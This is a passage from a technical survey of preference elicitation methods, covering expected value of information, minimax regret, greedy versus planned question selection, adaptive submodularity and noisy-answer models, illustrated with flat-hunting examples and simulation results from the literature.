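Here μ(x) is the expected utility of x before the question, v is the variance of the difference in utility between x₁ and x₂, and τ is the expected difference divided by √(v + 1). The functions φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal. For example, if x₁ and x₂ look equally good, τ is 0 and φ/Φ is 0.8. With v = 3 and a covariance of 1, the answer raises the expected utility of x by 0.4. The system can then search for four options at once: the two to ask about and one to recommend after each possible answer.

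In tests on six standard functions, with 20 repetitions each, the exact method did better than its competitors on five of the six when errors were rare. It was also competitive when 30% of comparisons among the best options were wrong. Expected improvement also did well in these 100-question tests, which suggests that short interviews often end before it gets stuck.

Wu and Gardner also show a case where the exact method did slightly worse than the simpler rule. On a function with two settings and error-free answers, the simpler rule was 0.0182 from the optimum after 50 questions and the exact method was 0.0191 from it. The exact method assumed noise that wasn't there, so it avoided pairs of similar options and compared points on either side of the estimated best. The simpler rule compared points very close to that estimate. The difference is tiny and comes from one example, but it shows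 that the formula is exact only for the assumed noise level. The formula also starts from an approximate belief, because the true posterior after earlier comparisons is not normal either. A real person might struggle with the simpler rule's nearly identical pairs, as with J and L.

EVOI is measured in utility, so it can also be used to compare questions with other ways of learning. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) consider an engineer who can either test a design or ask an expert which of two designs is better. They extend Wu and Gardner's formula, divide the value of each action by its cost and choose the action with the highest ratio. In simulations, the system mostly asked the expert when comparisons had a low cost, which saved many tests. When comparisons had a high cost or were noisy, it relied on tests and did about as well as a system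 that could not ask the expert.

### Searching large catalogues

A list of 1,000 products contains about 500,000 pairs. To find the pair with the highest EVOI directly, the system must consider 1,000 possible recommendations after each of two answers to every pair, or about a billion cases. The equivalence theorem removes the search over recommendations, which reduces the work about a thousandfold.

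Viappiani and Boutilier offer two faster methods. The greedy one starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then adds the option that raises the shortlist value most. If utilities are not negative and answers contain no errors, a pair found this way has at least 75% of the best possible shortlist value. For the flats, it selects C and then A or B, which gives a shortlist value of 0.68, compared with the best possible 0.75. The guarantee is weak, since 75% of 0.75 is 0.56, less than the 0.60 expected from C without asking any question.

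The other method, query iteration, applies step 2 of the proof repeatedly. It starts with any pair of options, replaces it with the options the system would recommend after each of the two possible answers, and repeats this until nothing changes. From A and C it reaches A and B in one step. It is fast and usually finds good questions, but it can end at a single option, which leaves the person nothing to choose between.

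Even this is slow for a million products, because each step searches the whole catalogue. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) treats the options in a question as points that can move through the space of attributes. The system adjusts these points gradually to increase EVOI, as engineers train a neural network. It then replaces each point with the real product it would recommend if the person chose that option, because the real products nearest to the points might differ only in an unimportant detail. By the theorem, this replacement does not lower EVOI if answers contain no errors. The search can end at a question that is better only than similar ones, so the researchers run it from several starting points. Their results were comparable to those of the best methods that search product by product.

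The same technique works for partial comparisons, such as "comedy or drama?", which suit spoken conversations and people who have not seen the particular films they would otherwise be asked to compare. Vendrov and colleagues interpret the answer as a preference that holds when everything else is equal.

*Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, estimates EVOI without a posterior. It trains neural networks on records of past conversations. One output predicts the next answer from the conversation so far, and another predicts how much the person will value the final recommendation. The EVOI formula requires only these two predictions.

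Martin and colleagues tested this on film ratings and music reviews, with simulated users who answered up to ten questions such as "Do you like science fiction?" and had a 10% chance of leaving at each step. The networks matched or improved on the Bayesian method and were usually faster, even though the simulated users had the linear utility functions that the Bayesian method assumes. The researchers also planned several questions ahead, but they could search exhaustively beyond the next question only for the smallest set, which had 18 film genres. The networks learned from conversations in which the questions were chosen at random. Records from a working system would cover fewer of the possible questions, and networks trained on them could predict little about questions the system had never asked.

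### Stopping when the best option is clear enough

The method in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* has the same aim as EVOI but does not calculate it. It re-ranks the options after every answer and so concentrates on comparisons with the option currently ranked first. The answers are ratios, such as "three times as good", and contain random errors. The method's main addition is a stopping rule.

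The rule first calculates the variance of the estimated difference between the leader and each rival. If only a chain of three comparisons connects two options, this variance is three times that of a single answer. Asking about the two directly reduces it to 0.75 times that of a single answer, a larger reduction than any other single question would give. From these variances the system calculates the probability that each rival is better than the leader by more than a tolerance, such as 5%. The sum of these probabilities is an upper limit on the chance that the recommendation is worse than the best option by more than the tolerance. The system stops asking questions when this limit falls to 10%. The limit remains valid when questions are chosen based on earlier answers, because it is calculated from the posterior.

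In an example with seven drinks, the method started with six comparisons, which limited the chance of a wrong choice to 35% with no tolerance. Two more questions lowered that limit to 5%, and the method stopped after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons, with water as the favourite.

Results were less favourable in simulations with 11 and 15 options, where the stopping rule saved between 11% and 36% of the additional questions allowed. Between 30% and 72% of runs reached the maximum number of questions without meeting the rule, most often when answers were noisy. Among the runs that met it, at most 9.5% had a loss above the tolerance, close to the permitted 10%. Under a more optimistic assumption about the size of errors, this rose to about 17% when answers were noisy, so the reliability of the 10% limit depends on how accurate the assumed noise is.

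The simulations also compared this focus on the leader with a rule that reduces total uncertainty about all the options. With 15 options, noisy answers and 30 comparisons, focusing on the leader found the best option in 56% of runs, and the other rule found it in 48%. With 45 comparisons, focusing on the leader found it in 65% of runs, compared with 67.5% when the system asked all 105 possible comparisons.

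## Minimax regret and questions chosen without a prior

Expected loss depends on the prior. If a person prefers flat A to flat B and w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, recommending A has an expected loss of 0.01. If instead most such people have w between 0.5 and 0.55, the expected loss is about 0.075. A designer who doesn't know how tastes are distributed can use the worst-case loss, which doesn't depend on the prior. For A it is 0.1, at w = 0.5.

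### A game against an adversary

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, describe the worst case as a game. The system recommends an option x. An imaginary adversary then picks any utility function u in the version space, and the option y that the person should have had, to make the loss as large as possible. Three definitions follow:

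pairwise regret of x against y = largest value of u(y) − u(x) over the version space

maximum regret of x = largest pairwise regret of x against any available option

minimax regret = smallest maximum regret of any available option

Before any questions, the flats have these regrets:

| Recommendation | Against A | Against B | Against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
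| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the system recommends A, the adversary picks w = 0, which makes A worth 0 and B worth 1, a loss of 1. If it recommends C, the largest loss the adversary can cause is 0.4, at either end of the interval. Minimax regret is therefore 0.4, and the system recommends C. With a linear utility function, the largest loss occurs at a corner of the version space, so the system needs to check only the corners.

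### Regret as a certificate

If the person has answered correctly and their utility function has the assumed form, their actual loss is at most the maximum regret of the recommendation, however the system chose its questions. If maximum regret is zero, the recommended option is the best, or tied for best, under every utility function in the version space, so it must be optimal for the person. For example, A has zero maximum regret after the person answers "A" to "A or C?".

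A correct answer cannot raise minimax regret, because it only removes utility functions that the adversary could have picked. But it may leave regret unchanged, for example when the system asks about an option that is worse than another on every attribute. An option's maximum regret is also an upper limit on its expected loss under any prior over the version space. For C, the limit is 0.4 and the expected loss under a uniform prior is 0.16.

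The certificate covers only the listed options. If flat D, worth 0.8 to everybody, is added after the person has chosen A over C, A's maximum regret rises from 0 to 0.2.

### The current-solution strategy

In the current-solution strategy, the system uses the minimax regret computation to choose a question, asking the person to compare the recommended option with the one the adversary picked. Minimax regret is unlikely to fall unless the answer gives new information about one of these two options.

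For the flats, the system recommends C and the adversary can pick A or B. If it picks A, the question is "A or C?". If the person says A, regret falls to zero. If they say C, w is at most 0.6 and the system switches to B, which loses 0.2 if w is 0.6. The question "A or B?" has a smaller worst-case regret. After either answer, the system recommends the chosen flat, and the most the person can lose is 0.1, at w = 0.5.

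But "A or C?" is still the better first question for someone who wants certainty. It can bring regret to zero in one question, while starting with "A or B?" always takes two. So the question that leaves the least regret after one answer is not always the one that brings regret to zero soonest.

No one has proved how fast the current-solution strategy reduces regret. Boutilier and colleagues contrast it with a rule that has a guarantee, called halve largest gap. This rule keeps a lower and an upper limit on each of the n numbers that define the utility function, and uses a bound query to halve the widest gap. After n questions, the widest gap is at most half what it was. Let m be the largest possible difference between the upper and lower limits on an option's utility. Minimax regret is never more than m, so it falls to ε or less after

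n · log₂(m/ε) questions

With 10 unknown numbers, m = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is about 43 questions. In some problems no faster reduction is possible. However, the rule also selects questions about numbers that don't affect the choice between available options, and in experiments the current-solution strategy worked much better.

### Setwise regret

Viappiani and Boutilier extend regret to a shortlist from which the person picks their favourite. The adversary picks the utility function before the person picks from the list. Setwise regret is the largest amount by which the best available option can exceed the best option on the list. The next table compares the setwise regret of each pair of flats with the regret that remains after the worst answer when the same pair is used as a question. It includes the nearly identical flats J and L.

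| Pair | Setwise regret | Regret after the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, C | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| J, L | 0.45 | 0.1 |

A and B are best in both columns, and their two values are equal. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if people answer without error, a list of k options with the lowest setwise regret is always also a choice query that leaves the least regret after the worst answer. The proof follows the same steps as the proof of the Bayesian version. The converse is false here too, as J and L show.

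Query iteration replaces each option in a question with the one the system would recommend if the person chose it. This can also improve a current-solution question and never makes its worst case worse. For a list of 506 houses, finding the best pair exactly took 277 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds for the current-solution pair. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) formulates the choice of several questions together as an optimisation against the worst answers.

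### How many questions bring regret to zero

Viappiani and Boutilier tested these methods on 187 student rentals with ten features, using simulated people who made no mistakes. They extended the current-solution strategy to show more than two options at a time by repeatedly adding the adversary's best reply to the options already on the list.

| Options per question | Questions until the recommendation was optimal | Questions until regret was zero |
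|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 25 | about 35 |
| 5 | about 10 | about 20 |

The last ten or so questions only proved that the recommendation was right. A system cannot skip them safely, because it doesn't know the person's actual loss. Showing the three options with the lowest individual regrets was much slower. It reduced regret no faster than random questions did for the first 35 questions, and it needed about 50 questions to bring regret to zero.

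Choosing the pair with the best worst case did not always work better over a whole interview either. On artificial product-configuration problems, it led for the first 30 questions, but the two faster methods then overtook it.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports a similar result for problems where the system plans a sequence of actions. The current-solution strategy found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown number, but needed more questions to prove that the plan was nearly optimal.

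Minimax regret can fall quickly even with billions of options. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, simulated people choosing a rental car from about 61 billion configurations, using a utility function with 378 unknown parameters. Most of their strategies reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, many of which concerned only a few attributes at a time. Regret reached zero only with strategies that also asked about complete cars, which is necessary to learn how much each group of attributes matters relative to the others. Comparisons of a few attributes at a time worked well for about ten questions and then fell behind questions that set numerical bounds.

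*RIGA* (2023), by Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, uses regret to choose routes through 300 cities with seven different costs. Its algorithm generates routes that suit different weightings of these costs, then asks regret-based questions to choose among them. It needed at most 25 questions. It does not guarantee the best possible route, because it compares only the routes it has generated.

### Guaranteed losses and excessive caution

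Boutilier and colleagues argue that limits on a utility function are often much easier to obtain than a credible prior over the tastes of many people. They also think that a good average does little to help someone who gets a bad recommendation. Some clients of automated procurement systems have objected to relying on a good average, and wanted a guaranteed limit on the money they might be losing, even if a large loss was unlikely.

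Minimax regret can sacrifice average value to provide that guarantee. In an example by Viappiani and Boutilier with two attributes and five options, it recommends an option that scores 0.5 and 0.3, which is not the best option for any weights. Its maximum regret is 0.50, compared with 0.55 for an option that scores 0.9 and 0.2. But if all weights are equally likely, the recommended option is worth 0.40 on average, and the other is worth 0.55.

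The recommendation can also depend on an option that the system would never recommend. Suppose only C and flat E are available, and E scores 0.9 for commute and 0.5 for rent. The maximum regret is 0.1 for E and 0.3 for C, so the system recommends E. If B then becomes available, the maximum regret rises to 0.5 for E and 0.4 for C. The system now recommends C, although there is no new information about whether the person prefers C or E.

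Boutilier and colleagues answer that pessimism matters little once questions have reduced regret to a very low level. That is a good defence for long interviews, but it doesn't help someone who leaves after three questions, while regret is still high.

### When one answer is wrong

Suppose a person with w = 0.3 misreads the listing and answers "A" to "A or C?". The system concludes that w is above 0.6, calculates a regret of zero, and stops. It recommends A, which is worth 0.3 to this person, while B is worth 0.7, so the actual loss is 0.4 despite the guarantee of zero. If the system had asked nothing and recommended C, the person would have lost only 0.1.

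*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) also warns of an empty version space. That would at least reveal the mistake, but Viappiani and Boutilier point out that it cannot occur with the current-solution strategy, because each answer the person can give fits some remaining utility function. The system therefore gets no warning that the certificate is false.

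Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, replace the version space with a probability distribution. Their pairwise expected regret is

average over w of max(0, u(y) − u(x))

As before, for each option x, the system then finds the option y against which x has the largest expected regret. It recommends the x for which this regret is smallest and asks the person to compare that x with the corresponding y. Under a uniform prior, C has an expected regret of 0.08 against either A or B, so the system again recommends C.

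If the system allows for a 10% error rate, the mistaken "A" no longer ends the interview. The system recommends A, but A has an expected regret of 0.06 against B. This is above the 0.05 threshold, so the system next asks "A or B?". The person truthfully says B, and the recommendation returns to C. One more truthful answer, to either "A or C?" or "B or C?", changes the recommendation to B, the person's favourite.

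Bourdache and colleagues compared this probabilistic method with one that treats answers as certain. They simulated 50 problems of choosing a bundle from 100 items within a weight limit, with about 24% of answers wrong. From the sixth question on, the probabilistic method's recommendation had at least 95% of the best possible utility in three quarters of the problems. The other method stopped sooner, but it never exceeded 94% and reached at most 90% in three quarters of the problems. The simulated errors followed the response model that the probabilistic method assumed, which favoured that method. Every simulated person also cared about only one of the five objectives, which makes early recommendations especially poor.

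The changed method requires a prior again and no longer provides the certificate. The new measure can even be lower than the expected loss, because it compares the recommendation with only one other option at a time. For C, the measure is 0.08 before any questions are asked, while the expected loss is 0.16.

Robust optimisation and counting mistakes can both allow for some inconsistent answers without using probabilities. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, take a large sample of possible weights and count how many answers each one contradicts. They keep the weights whose count is within a chosen margin of the lowest, and stop asking questions when one option is best for all the weights they kept. If the margin is one mistake, the wrong "A" doesn't rule out any weights, because those below 0.6 contradict only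 that answer.

Further answers gradually separate the true weights from the others. Suppose the true weights and another candidate predict different answers to ten of the questions, and the person errs 10% of the time. The other candidate then has, on average, eight more mistakes than the true weights, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The method needs no estimate of the error rate, but the designer must still choose the margin. A small margin may exclude the true weights after a few errors, while a large one prolongs the interview.

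## When choosing one question at a time is close to the best plan

In the flat-hunting example, the question that left the least regret after one answer was not the one that could bring regret to zero soonest. Halving, information gain, EVOI and the regret rules share this weakness because they are greedy, meaning that they choose each question as if it were the last. A system that planned the whole interview in advance would do at least as well, but planning takes far more computation. How much a greedy rule loses depends on what it measures and what the answers are for.

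### The best plan

In the formulation of Boutilier, the system can do two things at any point. It can recommend an option, which ends the interview, or it can pay for another question. The value V of a belief is the better of the two:

V(belief) = max of
- the best expected utility now
- for the best question: −cost + Σ P(answer) · V(belief after that answer)

(He also discounts later rewards slightly.) V appears on both sides because the value of a question depends on the questions that could follow it.

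Standard methods for solving such problems need a finite number of hidden states. Here the hidden state is a utility function, and V must assign a value to every probability distribution over utility functions. Searching ahead from the current belief is also difficult, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With 500,000 possible pairs and two answers to each, there are 10¹⁸ sequences of three questions and answers.

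Boutilier approximated V with a quadratic function for each type of question and fitted these functions before the interview. Fitting took over three hours on a 2002 computer for four outcomes and six possible decisions, and about 38 hours for 20 outcomes and 30 decisions. Choosing each question during the interview then took hundredths of a second. But the approximation was loose, and the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

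### When no single question seems worth asking

Suppose a flat-hunter is choosing between a safe flat with utility 0.6 and a top-floor flat above a bar, in a building with no lift. The top-floor flat has utility 1 if the person minds neither stairs nor noise, and 0 otherwise. The person has a 50% chance of minding stairs and, independently, a 50% chance of minding noise, so the top-floor flat has an expected utility of 0.25.

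If the system asks about stairs and the person doesn't mind them, the top-floor flat is still worth only 0.5 on average. The system recommends the safe flat whatever the answer, so the question's EVOI is zero. The question about noise has zero EVOI for the same reason. But a system that asks both can recommend the top-floor flat in the one case in four where it suits the person:

¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0.6 = 0.70

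The two questions together are worth 0.1. A greedy system that applies any penalty for asking a question asks neither. A planner would ask the second only after a favourable first answer, which takes 1.5 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile if the penalty per question is less than 0.067.

Boutilier gives a larger example. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and a person likes two neighbouring ones, but the system doesn't know which two. Each risky decision produces one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, while a safe decision has an expected utility of about 0.75. Even after the most helpful first answer, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision has an expected utility of 0.725, less than the safe one. A second or third answer identifies the pair and raises the expected utility to 0.95. When each question reduced utility by 0.02, the system asked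 nothing under the greedy rule, but with Boutilier's planner it asked questions and found the better decision.

### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection works well when questions don't need each other in this way. A function f that gives a value to each set of questions is submodular if adding a question to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one:

f(A ∪ {q}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {q}) − f(B) whenever B contains A

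This definition concerns sets chosen before any answers arrive. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended it to interviews. Let Δ(q | answers) be the expected benefit of question q given the answers so far. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

Δ(q | answers so far) ≥ Δ(q | the same answers and more)

for every possible set of further answers, not just on average. EVOI fails this test in the example above, where a favourable answer about stairs raises the value of the question about noise from 0 to 0.2.

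Halving passes this test. The benefit of an answer is the share of the original probability it rules out. If a question would split the remaining hypotheses into parts with original probabilities a and b, its expected benefit is 2ab/(a + b). This never falls when a or b rises, and further answers can't enlarge either part, so they can't raise the expected benefit. For the flats, "A or C?" initially splits the hypotheses into parts with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, which gives an expected benefit of 0.48. After the answer "A" to "A or B?", the parts are 0.4 and 0.1 and the expected benefit is 0.16. After the answer "B", it is zero.

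Golovin and Krause proved that, for any adaptive submodular benefit that is never negative, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the expected benefit of the best plan with the same number of questions. With three times as many questions as the best plan, it achieves at least 95%. This guarantee is weak for halving, because ten perfect halvings rule out 99.9% of the probability and two already rule out 75%, which is more than 63% of what ten achieve. A bound on the number of questions needed to finish is more useful.

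### The guarantee for halving

Suppose answers contain no errors, every question has two possible answers, and the system must identify one hypothesis. Let p_min be the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Then

expected questions with halving ≤ (ln(1/p_min) + 1) × expected questions in the best plan

To prove this, let p(S) be the total probability of a set S of hypotheses. If a plan asks a question when S is the set of hypotheses still possible, it reaches that question with probability p(S), so the plan's expected length is the sum of p(S) over all its questions.

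1. Suppose halving splits S into parts with probabilities a and b. The question adds a + b to the expected length, which equals ab(1/a + 1/b). The products p(x)p(y), over all pairs with x in one part and y in the other, add up to ab. We can therefore charge each separated pair p(x)p(y)(1/a + 1/b). Halving separates every pair exactly once, so these charges add up to its expected length.
2. Now group the pairs by the question that separates them in the best plan. Take one such question, which splits a set U into U₁ and U₂. Whenever halving still had members of both in S, it could have asked the same question. It chose a split at least as even, so 1/a + 1/b is at most 1/α + 1/β, where α and β are the probabilities of the members of U₁ and U₂ still in S.
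3. Fix a hypothesis y in U₂ and follow the interview in which y is true. The charges involving 1/α add up to at most p(y) times the sum of the fractions of U₁ removed at each step. The last removal contributes 1, and the earlier ones at most ln(1/p_min), because the remaining probability starts no higher than 1 and is at least p_min before the last removal. The same holds for hypotheses in U₁ and the charges involving 1/β.
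4. The pairs grouped under this question therefore cost at most p(U)·(ln(1/p_min) + 1). In the best plan, the question itself costs p(U). Adding up over all its questions gives the bound.

The factor is 7.9 for a thousand equally likely hypotheses and 14.8 for a million. Halving can do much better than this bound. The least likely of the four rankings of the flats has probability 0.1, which gives a factor of 3.3, but halving takes 2 questions and the best plan averages 1.8. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than log n for n hypotheses. If some hypotheses are extremely unlikely, raising their probabilities to about 1/n² before choosing questions keeps the factor of order log n.

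### Does the guarantee extend to information gain?

Bıyık and colleagues state a similar result for noisy answers. They claim that greedy information gain produces a sequence of questions at least 1 − ε times as informative as the best sequence, after log(1/ε) times as many questions. The argument has three premises:

1. The information that a set of answers gives about w never falls when the set grows.
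2. This information is a submodular function of the set.
3. For any such function, a theorem that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 guarantees that greedy selection comes this close to the best set.

The first premise is always true, and the second is true if errors on different questions are independent once w is known. The third is true when the set of questions is fixed in advance, so the argument works for a printed questionnaire. If the designer keeps adding the question with the highest gain, averaged over all possible answers to the earlier ones, the resulting list provides at least 63% as much information as the best list of the same length.

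In an interview, however, the system chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The guarantee then requires adaptive submodularity, which means that a question's expected gain never rises, whatever the earlier answers were. Information gain lacks this property. Suppose w is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and answers contain no errors. At first, "A or C?" gives only 0.08 bits, because the person almost certainly prefers C. If the person has just preferred C to B, however, w must be 0.5 or 0.8, and the same question gives 1 bit. Averaged over both answers to "B or C?", its gain falls to 0.02 bits, as the second premise requires.

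When questions allow many answers, both the proof and its conclusion can fail. Suppose one question reveals which of eight equally likely groups a person belongs to, which gives 3 bits. Each group has its own follow-up question, which gives 10 bits about a member but reveals only that anyone else is not a member. Before the group is known, a follow-up gives 1.8 bits on average. Two other, unrelated questions each have nine equally likely answers and give 3.17 bits. With two questions to ask, greedy selection picks the unrelated pair and gets 6.3 bits. Asking for the group and then the right follow-up gives 13 bits, more than twice as much.

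*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) cites an earlier proof that greedy information gain identifies a target near-optimally if the errors are independent given that target. The proof concerns how many questions it takes to find the target, so it doesn't establish the 63% figure for a fixed number of questions.

### Stopping when a question costs more than it tells

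The same gap affects a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when the difference is negative for every question. They state that stopping is optimal if and only if this happens.

The proof applies to any series of further questions. The total information from the series is the sum of what each question adds given the earlier answers. By submodularity, each question adds at most what it would if asked now. So if every question asked now would give less information than its cost, the whole series would also give less than its total cost.

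The three-weight example shows what goes wrong. Let each question cost 0.15 bits.

| Plan | Expected information | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "B or C?" only | 0.141 | 0.150 | −0.009 |
| Both questions, whatever the answers | 0.161 | 0.300 | −0.139 |
| "B or C?", then "A or C?" only if the person says C | 0.161 | 0.153 | +0.008 |

The best single question loses 0.009 bits, so the rule stops. The proof is correct for the third row, a list fixed in advance. But the plan in the last row needs its second question only 2% of the time, so it collects all the information with an average of 1.02 questions. The proof doesn't cover such a plan because it counts every question in the series as asked and averages the gains over earlier answers.

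The loss here is tiny, but it can be larger in other cases. If the unlikely answer left 1,024 equally likely possibilities instead of two, ten more halving questions would follow it and the plan would gain 0.16 bits, but the rule would still stop at once.

The other half of the theorem holds, because if a question gives at least as much information as it costs, asking it and then stopping is no worse than stopping now. The rule can therefore stop too early, but it never continues when stopping would be strictly better. In simulated robot tasks, the rule achieved nearly the best total of information minus cost.

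### When only the decision matters

The guarantee for halving assumes that the system must identify the exact hypothesis, but often the system only needs to learn which decision to make. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) group the hypotheses into classes, one for each decision, and study how quickly greedy rules find the right class.

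With n hypotheses, halving can need n/2 times as many questions as the best plan. In the earlier example, a person would live in exactly one of 50 districts, and the system can ask about only one district at a time. If the only flat on offer is in district 50, one question about that district settles whether the person would live there. But every question separates one district from the other 49, so halving has no reason to prefer that one. It may ask about districts 1, 2, 3 and so on, which takes about 25 questions on average.

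Measuring information about the class alone solves the district problem, but Golovin and colleagues prove that it can need on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the best plan. The ratio grows at the same rate in the following case. A person's choice between two flats depends on a single concern out of 64, such as parking or pets. The system doesn't know which concern decides the choice or which flat that concern favours. It can ask about one concern, and the person names a flat or says they don't care. It can also ask whether the deciding concern is on a list of 32.

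The list question gives no information about which flat is better, while a question about a single concern gives 1/64 of a bit. The greedy rule therefore goes through the concerns one by one and needs 32.5 questions on average. A planner can identify the concern with six list questions and then ask about it, which takes seven questions in all. With 1,024 concerns, the greedy rule needs 512.5 questions on average and the planner needs 11. EVOI fails in the same way as the greedy rule. Plain halving does well here because it favours questions that help identify the concern, although it failed with the districts.

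Golovin and colleagues propose EC² (equivalence class edge cutting), which handles both cases. It draws an edge between every two hypotheses that call for different decisions and weights it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The system asks the question expected to cut the most weight and stops when no edges remain.

| Problem | Edges | Question | Edges cut on average |
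|---|---|---|---|
| 50 districts | 49 | district 50 | 49 |
| | | any other district | 2 |
| 64 concerns | 4,096 | list of 32 concerns | 3,072 |
| | | one concern | 189 |
| stairs and noise | 3 | stairs | 2.5 |

EC² also selects a first question in the example with stairs and noise, where EVOI was zero, because cutting edges counts as progress even when the recommendation hasn't changed yet.

Golovin and colleagues used the fact that the weight of the cut edges is adaptive submodular to derive a bound on the cost of greedy selection of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the cost of the best plan. They relied on a general theorem about adaptive submodular functions whose proof turned out to contain an error. Golovin and Krause replaced the theorem with a weaker version, in which the logarithmic factor is squared. Harris and Nagarajan then disproved both versions in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation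 Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), using an example with four tests. Both versions imply that greedy selection is optimal in that example, but its cost is 15% higher than that of the best plan. It starts with a test that overlaps two others, which makes both less useful.

Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) had meanwhile proved a bound four times as large as the original in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, and their bound still holds. For EC² with a thousand equally likely hypotheses, it raises the guaranteed factor from 15 to 59. The counterexample shows that the original proof is unsound, but not that EC² ever exceeds the original bound. The bound for halving is unaffected because the direct proof above doesn't use the theorem.

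### Adding errors to the classes

Golovin and colleagues convert the problem with noisy answers into one without errors. If exactly one of N answers will be wrong, they replace each hypothesis with N copies, one for each possible mistake. All copies of a hypothesis belong to one class, so the system doesn't need to find out which mistake occurred. This assumes that errors are persistent, so asking the same question again gives the same wrong answer.

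The bound then depends on the least likely combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of mistakes, which makes it useless for many ordinary noise models. With 20 questions and independent 10% errors, the probability that every answer is wrong is 10⁻²⁰, so even the original factor is at least 93. But asking all 20 questions takes at most 20 times as many questions as the best plan.

For such cases they use a faster approximation, which chooses the question expected to most increase the sum of the hypotheses' squared probabilities. They tested it on finding which of four economic theories describes a person's choices between gambles. With 1,000 simulated people who made logistic errors, the approximation identified the theory more accurately than information gain, which did better than random questions. Halving, EVOI and asking the least predictable question all did worse than random questions.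 When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation. The researchers then asked 11 real people 30 questions each, and seven chose mostly as if they were maximising the average payoff.

Chen and colleagues extended EC² directly to noisy answers. They show that the natural approach, multiplying an edge's weight by the probability of the answer under each of its two hypotheses, can favour a coin flip over an informative question. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and only the third calls for a different decision. A random answer reduces the total weight by 0.18, while an error-free question that identifies the first hypothesis reduces it by 0.112 on average. Their rule, ECED, reduces a hypothesis's weight only if the answer is not the one it makes most likely. It also subtracts the amount that pure noise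 would contribute, so a coin flip scores zero.

They prove a bound for yes-or-no questions whose error rates don't depend on the hypothesis, which allows constant noise but not logistic noise. If an optimal plan with a stricter error target needs k questions, ECED needs at most on the order of

k · (log(kn/δ) · log(n/δ))²

questions to bring the probability of a wrong decision below δ, with a further factor that depends on the error rates. For k = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the squared term alone is above 14,000. The theorem shows that the number of questions grows slowly with n, but it gives no usable limit for an interview.

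### When greedy selection is exactly optimal

In some settings, choosing one question at a time is as good as planning the whole sequence. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) proves this for entropy reduction when the person's utility function is linear and two other conditions hold. First, the probability of a mistaken answer may depend on which option is truly best, but not otherwise on the person's weights in the utility function. Second, the system must be able to construct options freely enough to divide its current belief about those weights in the best proportion.

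Under the first condition, a question's information gain depends only on how it divides the belief. For a pair with a 10% error rate, if the person truly prefers the first option with probability u, the gain is

h(0.1 + 0.8u) − 0.469

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The maximum is 0.531 bits, at u = ½. No plan can therefore gain more than 0.531 bits per question on average, or 10.6 bits from 20 questions. If the system can always construct an even split, greedy selection reaches this maximum every time. Earlier answers have no effect on how much the next question can reveal, so there is no reason to accept a worse question now for the sake of a better one later.

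If the options can vary continuously in every attribute, there is always a pair that splits the belief evenly, but there may not be one that splits it in another proportion. For example, if people made one kind of mistake more often than the other, the best split might be one third to two thirds, but when the belief is centred symmetrically on zero, every pair splits it evenly.

With a fixed list of options, the system usually has to accept a split that is only approximately even. Pallone and colleagues show that, at a 10% error rate, the resulting loss is at most 9.2·(u − ½)² bits per question. For "A or C?", where u is 0.4, the bound is 0.092 bits and the actual loss is 0.019. If every question in the interview comes this close to an even split, the total information gained is close to the best any plan could achieve.

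Logistic noise violates the first condition, which is why an even split such as "J or L?" can still reveal almost nothing.

Besides entropy, Pallone and colleagues measured how often the system mispredicted the person's choices. In simulations, greedy entropy reduction did about as well on this measure as choosing each question to minimise those errors directly, and it needed far less computation.

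## How fast estimates converge when answers contain random errors

With a constant 10% error rate, a question that splits the system's belief evenly yields 0.531 bits, however much the system already knows. Under logistic noise, the yield shrinks as the system learns, because the questions that still split its belief concern options the person values almost equally. An extra decimal place of accuracy therefore requires a few more questions under constant noise, but about a hundred times as many in total under logistic noise.

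Both rates assume that the response model is correct and that errors are independent, so a person who answers a question wrongly may answer it correctly when asked again. Persistent errors and wrong response models need separate analysis.

### Constant noise

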